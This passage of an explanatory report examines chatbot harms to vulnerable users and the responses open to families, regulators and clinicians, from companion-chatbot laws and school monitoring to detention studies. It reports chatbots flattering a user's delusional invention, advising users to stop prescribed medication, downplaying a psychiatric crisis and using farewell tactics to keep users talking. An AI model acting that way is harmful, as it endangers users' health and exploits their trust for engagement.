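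MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026. All twelve require a crisis referral. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to users who talk of harming others, and Georgia and Washington extend it to self-harm connected with eating disorders. MultiState mentions no duty in any of these laws to contact a relative or the police.

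Newer laws mainly regulate how chatbots treat children. In September 2026 California began requiring developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. The same set of laws limits chatbot sessions (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October New York banned twelve kinds of chatbot feature for minors, such as pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm. The ban takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $25,000 (Xinhua 2026, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*), and a developer could have to shut the chatbot down (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In Congress, the CHAT Act, introduced in September 2025, would require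 companies to tell a parent immediately when a minor has a conversation involving suicidal thoughts.

China already requires companies to notify a third party in some emergencies, whether the user is an adult or a child. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the measures, which took effect on July 15, 2026. Users must give the company their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If the company detects a threat to the user's life or a major loss of property, it must step in and promptly contact that person. Parents of minors must also be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

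The financial trigger could help families whom OpenAI's alert leaves out, such as those of people who spend their savings on an invention. But the measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services that offer no continuing emotional interaction, so they might not cover a man who developed his theory with an ordinary assistant. Users can choose their contact but must name one, so someone with no close friends may have to name a brother he avoids. Even when somebody has been harmed, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company.

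An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user had thought was private could make things worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final measures require the company to intervene but no longer require a person to take over. They also forbid companies from keeping users talking after they ask to leave, which addresses the farewell tactics discussed earlier without involving the family.

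### Lawsuits over failure to warn

The parents of the 16-year-old, Adam Raine, alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing effective to stop the conversations. They also alleged that ChatGPT gave their son harmful advice. Among other things, they asked the court to order alerts to parents when minors express suicidal thoughts.

Courts have considered a similar duty for therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who has reason to think a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenspoon*, a state appeals court refused to extend this duty to a psychiatrist who had not told parents that their daughter was suicidal. It thought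 such a duty would damage the confidentiality on which treatment depends.

If judges reasoned about chatbots in the same way, the families of people killed by a user would have a stronger claim than the families of adult users who killed themselves. But ChatGPT is not a therapist and, as Axios notes, was not bound by therapists' reporting rules. Still, a company whose staff have read a user's messages and closed the account can hardly claim ignorance. If courts made companies liable for whatever their reviewers had seen, companies might review less or report nearly everyone. Courts would do better to ask whether the company followed a reasonable procedure.

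Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Levy, they accuse it of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. If they win, the company may have to change how ChatGPT behaves, which could help users whose relatives would never have received a warning.

### Samaritans Radar

In 2014, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide helpline, tried sending alerts about people without their consent. Its free Twitter plug-in, Samaritans Radar, looked for phrases such as "hate myself," "help me" and "need someone to talk to." Anyone could sign up to monitor the people they followed. If one of those people posted such a phrase, the subscriber received an email with a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

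Samaritans launched the plug-in on October 29, suspended it on November 7 and closed it for good the following March. It monitored people without asking for their consent or telling them. Many Twitter users with mental health problems said they would have to censor their posts and would lose a place to find support. A petition quoted in the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* pointed out that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to target people when they were especially low. Others made fun of the false alarms, which were hard to avoid because "help me" was one of the phrases that triggered an alert.

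All the tweets were public, so the charity could fairly say that a follower might have seen them anyway and that Radar only gave a friend a second chance to notice. Critics still found Radar intrusive, because someone who posts a gloomy remark doesn't expect a program to pick it out and send it to an old boyfriend. People have more reason to expect privacy in a conversation with a chatbot than on Twitter.

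Some people wanted the alerts. HuffPost UK's *Why the Samaritans Were the Worst Possible People to Run Samaritans Radar* mentions Ant Meads, a man with depression who sometimes used Twitter to call for help and would have welcomed a system that told his friends. The article argues that people would have received an app under his control very differently. Radar lasted nine days, too short to show whether any alert helped, so its failure is better evidence about consent than about effectiveness.

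### Monitoring in schools

American schools have used such alerts for much longer. Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* that about 1,500 school districts use software from a company called Gaggle to monitor about six million students. The software scans what students write on school accounts and devices at any hour. When it finds possible signs of suicide, violence or bullying, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious.

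Human review did not prevent false alarms. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that its officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 came from homework. These alerts were much less accurate than the 83% assumed for suicide alerts in the earlier example, but Gaggle looks for a wider range of problems and may pass on doubtful cases because it expects a counselor to check them.

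Some school alerts have led to arrests or involuntary hospital examinations. In Tennessee, the software flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke to friends about killing Mexicans. She was arrested that morning, and her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. The chief executive of Gaggle, which makes the software, said the school had misused it. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations of children. Some of those children may have been in danger, but nobody has published what happened to them afterward.

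A correct alert can also do harm by revealing something else. In Vancouver, Washington, alerts may have outed at least six students to school staff because the students had written about their sexuality or gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had revealed a student's sexuality to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023. The digital rights group EFF reports that Gaggle and another company have since removed LGBTQ terms from the words they look for. That doesn't help when a student mentions both distress and sexuality in the same message. OpenAI's alerts protect teenagers better because they leave out what the teenager wrote, although a hostile father who gets an alert may immediately demand to see the chat.

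Schools believe the software has saved lives, and Lawrence officials say it has detected dozens of imminent threats. They may be right, but Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that it lowers suicide rates or violence, and a 2023 review by the research organization RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three years, about the cost of employing one more counselor. One of the RAND researchers said that more alerts won't prevent suicides if there aren't enough counselors to answer them.

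### Whether people will stop confiding

The main privacy objection is that people will stop telling a chatbot anything that could get them reported. A woman who has told only a chatbot that she wants to die may decide to tell nobody. Then no alert would be sent, and the chatbot would not refer her to a hotline either.

Suppose 1,000 people at serious risk would confide in a chatbot that only gives out hotline numbers, and it detects the danger in 800 cases. If the company starts alerting relatives and 300 of the 1,000 stop confiding in it, the chatbot will detect the danger in about 560 cases. Those 560 people get a relative's help as well as a number, while 240 who would have received a number get nothing. Whether the alerts help overall depends on how much more a relative's call achieves than a hotline number and on how many people would stop confiding, and nobody has good figures for either.

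The evidence that monitoring makes people censor themselves is mostly anecdotal. When Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, found out that her school used Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. A counselor in Vancouver found the software good at catching talk of suicide but said students get around it once they know it has flagged them. Twitter users said they would censor themselves because of Radar, but the charity withdrew it before anyone could measure whether they did.

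But people who know about an alert can use it deliberately, as Meads wanted to. In one case, a middle school student near Seattle, who may have been a victim of trafficking, knew that a staff member was reading what Gaggle flagged and used the alerts to ask for help. This is a good reason to tell users exactly what will trigger an alert, who will see it and what it will include. Vague warnings that a company "may contact others" would probably frighten more people than they help.

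### Family exclusion orders in Singapore

Singapore lets relatives restrict an adult's gambling without his agreement. According to the National Council on Problem Gambling's page *Apply Family Exclusion Order*, someone may apply to exclude a family member whose gambling has seriously harmed the family. The order covers the two casinos, gaming machine rooms in private clubs, and online betting with the state-owned operator, Singapore Pools.

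The council contacts the applicant within three working days. According to NCPG, a committee of assessors usually holds a hearing about two weeks after the application, and the gambler receives a summons. He can consent or object. If he objects but doesn't attend, the committee may decide without him. When the family has already suffered serious harm and more is imminent, the council can impose a provisional order before the hearing.

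Few families have used these orders. GGRAsia, a casino news site, reports that they made up fewer than 1% of active casino exclusions at the end of 2015. The share was that low partly because the total included almost 215,000 foreigners who had excluded themselves, some because employers reportedly required it, and about 42,000 people whom the law excluded automatically, for example after bankruptcy. Even so, there can't have been more than a few thousand family orders. The small number doesn't show whether the orders worked, and a gambler shut out of a casino may bet elsewhere.

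The procedure improves on a family acting alone because someone outside the family makes the decision and the gambler can respond. The assessors have to judge only whether his gambling harms the family, not whether it is good for him.

### Could a family ask for a review?

Chatbot companies could borrow some of this. Suppose the accountant's wife could ask OpenAI to review his account. She would describe what she had seen, such as his resignation and the money he had spent on the device. OpenAI could check whether ChatGPT had been praising the device for months. Neither has all the facts, since she doesn't know what the chatbot told him and the reviewers don't know that he has missed a mortgage payment.

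If the reviewers agreed that something was wrong, they could start by changing their own product, for example by having ChatGPT stop relying on its earlier praise and give the strongest objection to his theory. They should tell him what they changed and that someone had raised a concern, because a hidden change would have the same faults as one his wife made secretly. They should tell her only that they had received her request. If they found signs of suicide or violence, they would follow their existing procedures.

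The husband would probably guess who had complained, and he might take the complaint as proof that his wife and OpenAI were working against him. She should talk to him first, unless that would be dangerous. Some people would report relatives merely because they dislike chatbots, so the company should ask what specifically happened and reject complaints that say only that someone is always using one.

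A company could change its chatbot's answers on its own, but it should not decide alone whether to suspend an adult's account at a relative's request. It earns money from keeping users, and it may also want to be rid of a user whose family might sue. An independent panel like Singapore's would be fairer, provided it considered problems such as unpaid rent or neglected children and not how strange the user's beliefs were. A panel that judged beliefs, such as a user's private theory of physics, would have much the same trouble as the courts before *Katz*.

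Even a fair ban would be hard to enforce. Singapore has only two casinos, and guards can check identity cards at the door. A chatbot company may know a user only by an email address, and a banned user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did. To keep one man away from every chatbot, the state would have to make chatbot companies identify all their adult users, and he could still run a model on his own computer. That is too much surveillance of everyone else for a restriction he could quickly evade.

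A controlling husband could also abuse the reviews. Suppose his wife has been using a chatbot to plan how to leave him, and he reports that she has a delusion that he is dangerous. If the company confirms that she has an account, he learns that she uses the chatbot. If it suspends the account, she loses a source of help. If it tells him that the reviewers found no delusion, he may conclude that she has been talking about the marriage.

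For this reason the company should give every applicant the same reply, whether or not it finds an account or changes anything. It should also consider the possibility of abuse when reading the wife's messages, since a woman who writes that her husband tracks her phone may be right. Telling her about his complaint is fair, and may warn her that he is preparing to call her unstable in court. But a notice on a screen he watches could put her in danger, so the company should show it only inside a conversation she has opened, and never send it to a shared email address.

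## Getting clinicians involved, with and without consent

A chatbot company can change how its product answers a user, but it takes a clinician to examine him and find out why he has stopped sleeping. Involving one also changes who makes the decisions, because a doctor may recommend a drug he doesn't want and, in an emergency, can have him held in a hospital. Unless someone is in danger, a family should start with options that leave him in control.

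### Offering to go along

The gentlest route is to go with the person to a doctor he already knows, about a problem he already admits. Suppose the engineer has tested the accountant's device and found that it uses more energy than it produces, and the accountant has accused him of taking a bribe from an oil company. The accountant won't see anyone about his beliefs, but he complains of headaches and bad nights. His wife might say, "Will you see Dr. Patel about your sleep? I'll drive you, and I'd like to come in for the first ten minutes and tell her I'm worried about the project too." If she hid her worry about the project, his symptoms would be a pretext. He may refuse to let her come in, but an appointment without her is still better than none.

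A family doctor can also look for causes unrelated to the chatbot. Thyroid disease, steroids, stimulants and recreational drugs can cause sleeplessness and strange ideas.

If the doctor suspects psychosis, the person may qualify for an early psychosis service, a clinic that combines medication with therapy, family support and help with work or study. Stephan Taylor, who chairs psychiatry at the University of Michigan and helps run such a clinic, told Gavin that people who reach specialized care sooner after their symptoms begin respond better and do better in the long term. Part of that advantage may come from other differences between patients, since those who get there quickly may be more likely to have an attentive family. Many of these clinics take calls from relatives, so a mother can describe her son's behavior before he agrees to anything. American programs often accept only teenagers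 and young adults, so the accountant, at 43, would probably need an ordinary psychiatrist.

Someone who is attached to a companion chatbot but not deluded does not need a psychosis clinic. A therapist who treats insomnia, grief or loneliness would suit them better, if they want one.

### What a relative may tell a clinician

Confidentiality limits what a clinician may say about a patient, but it generally doesn't stop the clinician from listening to his family. A receptionist who tells a patient's wife "we can't discuss him with you" is usually right, but she can answer that she only wants to give information. She may get no reply, because even confirming that he is a patient could break the rules. American privacy law does let clinicians share relevant facts with a relative involved in a patient's care if the patient agrees or doesn't object, and sometimes when he is too ill to decide.

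What she writes may not stay secret, because patients can usually ask to see their records and a doctor may be unable to raise her concerns without revealing their source. She should write only what she could defend to her husband, and tell him she has written unless that would put her in danger. If she is afraid of him, she should say so in the first line and ask the doctor not to name her.

Writing to a loved one's doctor is easier to justify than reading the loved one's phone, because the writer reports only what they witnessed and someone with training decides what it means. A careful clinician will still treat the letter as one person's evidence and see the patient alone, in case the writer is abusive.

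One page of dated facts helps more than a theory about AI psychosis. The accountant's wife might bring this:

| Date | What she saw or heard |
|---|---|
| March 3 | He resigned. He was sleeping six hours and chatting for about two hours a night. |
| April 20 | The device failed the engineer's test. He said an oil company had paid the engineer. |
| May 2 | He spent $3,200 of their savings on parts. |
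| May 6 to 9 | He slept about three hours a night and wasn't tired. |
| May 10 | He stopped his blood pressure tablets and said the chatbot had told him they dull the mind. |

A doctor would first notice the four nights in May as a possible sign of mania. The wife should also tell the doctor about any drug or alcohol use, earlier episodes, mental illness in his family, threats, or guns in the house. If he has agreed to show her a conversation, she can bring that too.

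Clinicians may not think to ask about chatbots. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that they ask routinely when a patient has new psychosis, unstable moods or changed behavior. They want clinicians to find out what the person uses the chatbot for, how human it seems to them, how far they trust it, and whether they turn to it mostly when sleepless, intoxicated or under stress. They also suggest reading excerpts together with the patient. When he spoke to Gavin, Taylor had not yet treated anyone whose psychosis began with a chatbot, but he had started asking his patients about their chatbot use.

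People in treatment may not tell their therapist about their most serious problems. Laura Reiley told Hepburn, host of the podcast CrisisTalk, that her daughter did not confide in her therapist. The daughter told a ChatGPT persona called Harry that she was going to kill herself after Thanksgiving.

### The young man who talked to "Noah"

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) gives a fuller account of the 19-year-old who made a chatbot called Noah his main confidant. His case shows what a clinical team can learn by asking. He came to a first-episode psychosis program withdrawn and behaving oddly. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors prescribed daily tablets of paliperidone, an antipsychotic, and his parents helped him take them.

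Six weeks later he had improved only a little. His parents noticed that he had grown secretive, and he was spending most evenings alone with the chatbot. At that point a team could easily have decided that the drug didn't work for him.

A peer support worker, someone whose job draws on their own experience of mental illness, got on very well with him and learned that he talked to Noah for several hours a day. When he worried about the paliperidone, Noah encouraged him to skip doses.

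The team asked Noah about the relationship without debating whether he was right, and told him they were concerned that the advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, they explained that chatbots tend to agree with their users and are not clinicians. He and the team then wrote a safety plan. He would delete the chat history, turn off the memory, use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks, and look for support mainly in an in-person group for people with social anxiety. With his and his parents' agreement, they also replaced the tablets with a long-acting injection, which soon became monthly. They presented it as a way to spare him a daily decision about medication, and he accepted it on those terms.

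Over about three months, he held his delusions less firmly. He went to more social groups, used the chatbot less, and said he was disappointed in it for misleading him about the medication.

Because the team changed so much at once, we can't tell from the case which change helped. The simplest explanation is that he had been missing doses and now received the drug reliably, which fits how closely his stability followed his acceptance of the injections. But he might have refused the injection without the peer worker, or stopped going to the group if he had still spent every evening with Noah. He might also have improved with time. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that he could have had other reasons for skipping doses, such as not recognizing that he was ill, and that no study has yet tested long-acting injections for people whose chatbots discourage treatment.

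The case is better evidence that asking matters. The patient's parents had noticed his secrecy, and his doctors had seen a drug apparently fail, but none of them knew about Noah's advice until the patient told someone he liked. The case also shows that a young man with active delusions can agree to limits on a chatbot he confides in. Anyone who follows the plan should give the team a copy of the chat history before deleting it.

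### Restricting a chatbot during acute illness

The man with drug-induced mania in the report by Shah and Morrin was much more unwell. His partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department in England after he had slept about five hours in six nights. Doctors offered him olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but he turned it down, citing advice from ChatGPT. When he asked the chatbot why he was in the hospital, it replied that others could mistake an experience as intense as his for a mental health crisis.

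The doctors decided he lacked the capacity to consent to admission and detained him. His partner told them about the long, emotional conversations, and he later gave Shah and Morrin the transcript. On the ward he accepted olanzapine and had therapy and help with sleep, and the staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into a care plan for his devices. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and recognized more of what had happened, so the doctors ended the detention. He agreed to keep the restriction when he went home.

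Shah and Morrin propose that clinicians discuss a "digital safety care plan" of this kind with patients during acute psychosis. They accept that such a restriction interferes with the right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They think it was justified in this case because the patient lacked capacity to decide about chatbot use, and because the limit was narrow, temporary and regularly reviewed. A family that hides a laptop at home rarely provides any of those protections. A good plan would also specify who keeps the devices, how the patient can still reach friends and a lawyer, and what would end the restriction.

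This case doesn't prove that the restriction worked either. The drugs he had taken were more likely the cause of the episode, and he was recovering from them at the same time. During a later voluntary stay at a private hospital, he refused olanzapine again. This time the doctors found he had the capacity to refuse, so they stopped the drug, and he kept improving. He also reports that a different chatbot, given the same prompt, suggested seeing a doctor. Perhaps some patients could give up one chatbot and keep using another, though no one has tested that.

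### Crisis lines and mobile teams

Sometimes a family can't wait two weeks for an appointment, even though nobody is about to get hurt. Suppose the woman who stopped her antipsychotic has been off it for nine days. She sleeps less and has begun to wonder about the neighbors, but she still eats with her brother and talks to him. He can call a crisis line and describe this without putting her on the phone. The number is 988 in the United States, and in England he can call 111 and choose the mental health option.

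The counselor may be able to send a mobile crisis team, usually a mental health worker and a colleague, to see her at home. The team can assess her there, speak to her prescriber and arrange an appointment for the next day. Many areas have no team, or none at night. A visit from strangers is a bigger step than a letter to her doctor, and she could end up in the hospital. Before agreeing to one, her brother should ask who will come and whether the police will be with them, and mention any weapons. He should also tell her that they're coming, unless he thinks she would run away or hurt someone.

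### When the chatbot makes the referral

Chatbots also direct people to help. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT now shows distressed users local helplines, which they can message with one click. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis. Therapy companies have built something closer to this. According to EMARKETER's *Mental health brands add AI companions to compete with general-purpose chatbots*, a therapist at Talkspace can step in when its chatbot flags a risk of suicide, violence or abuse. Grow Therapy (2026) launched a chatbot for its clients to use between sessions. Neither is much help to someone who talks only to a companion chatbot and has never looked for a therapist.

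Chatbots don't always refer users to help when they should. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that when researchers posed as troubled teenagers, general-purpose chatbots failed to suggest suitable help in about a quarter of the conversations, and companion chatbots did worse. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found that ChatGPT Health, a medical version launched in January 2026, missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases.

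Even when a chatbot refers people to a helpline, they may ignore the advice. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterward, including those whose chatbot kept recommending one. One person found the repeated advice so frustrating that they gave up and went to sleep. But 20% sought professional care after the conversation, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested.

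The survey's 53 respondents were volunteers recruited through a mental health charity. Most were pleased with their chatbot, and only four described active suicidal thoughts. The survey found no helpline calls, but that doesn't mean such users never make them. If 5% did, a sample this small would still contain no callers about 7% of the time. The survey also doesn't show that the chatbot caused anyone to seek care, since some would have done so anyway.

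A third of the respondents had turned to a chatbot because they feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to burden anyone. Several of the mental health experts Ajmani and colleagues interviewed thought a chatbot should help the user name a person to turn to, not just repeat a phone number. A sister can make it easier for the user to name her by saying, on an ordinary day, that she would rather get a call at three in the morning than hear about a problem later.

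### When doctors may detain someone

American states generally allow doctors to hold a person briefly if a mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. Many states also include people who can't meet basic needs such as food and shelter. In England and Wales, doctors can detain someone in hospital for up to 28 days if the person has a sufficiently serious mental disorder and detention is necessary for their health or safety, or to protect other people. This standard is broader because it includes the person's health.

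Absorption alone doesn't meet either test. The widower who enjoys his evenings with a companion has no disorder. A woman who chats until five every morning may be dependent and miserable, but she isn't in immediate danger. Even a firm delusion usually isn't enough in the United States if the person eats, has somewhere to live and threatens nobody. The accountant could believe in the bribed engineer for years without qualifying. If he threatens the engineer and goes looking for his address, his wife should call the emergency services.

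The procedure varies by state. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes how it works in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A relative calls a public hotline, and an official decides whether the report is serious enough to act on. Officials approve 84% of calls. Police then take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor is supposed to examine them within two hours. The doctor can order a stay of up to five days, and only a court can extend it. An official may turn down a caller who didn't see or hear the behavior firsthand, which is another reason to keep dated notes.

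Detention is more limited than the conservatorships that parents of cult members once obtained. A doctor who doesn't know the family decides, based on whether the person is dangerous rather than what they believe, and the stay is short.

### What happened to borderline patients

Doctors tend to hospitalize the sickest people, so comparing them with those sent home would make hospitalization look harmful even if it helped. Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65. In Allegheny County's emergency departments, the next free doctor takes the most urgent case waiting, so chance largely decides which doctor a patient gets. Doctors near the lenient end of the range hospitalized 64% of the people they evaluated, and those near the strict end hospitalized 93%.

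The researchers compared patients who arrived at the same hospital during similar shifts but happened to get stricter or more lenient doctors. Suppose the strict doctors admit 20 more of every 100 patients than the lenient ones do, and 0.2 more of every 100 die by suicide or overdose. If the patients were otherwise alike, the extra admissions account for the extra deaths. Dividing 0.2 by 20 gives a rise of one percentage point in the risk of death for each person admitted.

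That is roughly what they found. Among people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release, hospitalization raised the chance of death by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to about 2.1%. It raised the chance of a violent criminal charge from 3.3% to about 5.9%. For every 1,000 such patients, that means about ten more deaths and 26 more people facing charges.

Losing work and housing may explain part of this. People's earnings fell by $1,128 in the quarter after the evaluation, about 19% of what employed patients had been earning, and more of them ended up in homeless shelters. Hospitalization didn't lead to more outpatient treatment.

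In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer doubts that patients reach doctors at random and that doctors affect them only by deciding whether to hospitalize them. Emanuel and colleagues checked the first point and found that patients' recorded characteristics didn't predict how strict their doctor was. On the second, they note that different doctors treat people once they reach the ward. This evidence is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out unrecorded differences between patients, or a lenient doctor who spends an extra half hour calming someone down.

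The result applies to about 43% of the people evaluated, those doctors would disagree about admitting. It can't apply to someone every doctor would admit, such as a man who arrives with a knife and a plan to kill his neighbor, because there is no similar man who was sent home to compare him with. Hospitalization may save many such people. The county also admitted 78% of those it evaluated, which is high. In a place that admits only half, the borderline patients would be sicker and might benefit more from hospitalization.

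This study therefore gives a family no reason to hesitate to call for help in a clear emergency. In a doubtful case, though, even a few days in a hospital may do harm, and the family can ask the doctor about alternatives, such as a visit from the crisis team the next morning or a relative staying overnight.

### Early treatment without consent

Many relatives think the law makes them wait too long. By the time a man is dangerous, he may have lost his marriage, his savings and several months in which treatment might have worked better. A person with a delusion often can't see that he is ill, so he may never ask for help. Some patients agree with these relatives, including one of the Dutch patients with a self-binding directive. The man in Shah and Morrin's report, who had felt he was thinking more clearly than ever, later wrote that he had been losing control.

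This is a good argument for acting early when someone is evidently psychotic, is getting worse by the day, and has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. English law allows this because the patient's health can be a ground for detention. But forced care may not bring the same benefits as early care in general, because early psychosis services depend on people coming back week after week, and someone who feels betrayed by the first admission may avoid every clinic afterward. The argument is weaker still for someone who is merely absorbed in a chatbot, since doctors would have no clear illness to treat.

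Researchers are also looking for ways to prevent detention. Stanford Impact Labs' *Improving Medication Adherence to Reduce Involuntary Hospitalizations* describes a planned trial in Allegheny County that will pay people to take their medication and measure whether fewer of them are hospitalized against their will. Payment also puts pressure on patients, but they can refuse it, unlike detention.

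When doctors do detain someone, relatives can limit the damage. If the woman who stopped her antipsychotic goes into the hospital, her brother can ask whether she wants him to tell her employer that she is ill, without naming the illness. He can pay her share of the rent and give the ward his dated notes, including what the chatbot told her about her diagnosis. If she is too angry to see him, he can leave her clothes and phone charger with the nurses and ask when to try again.
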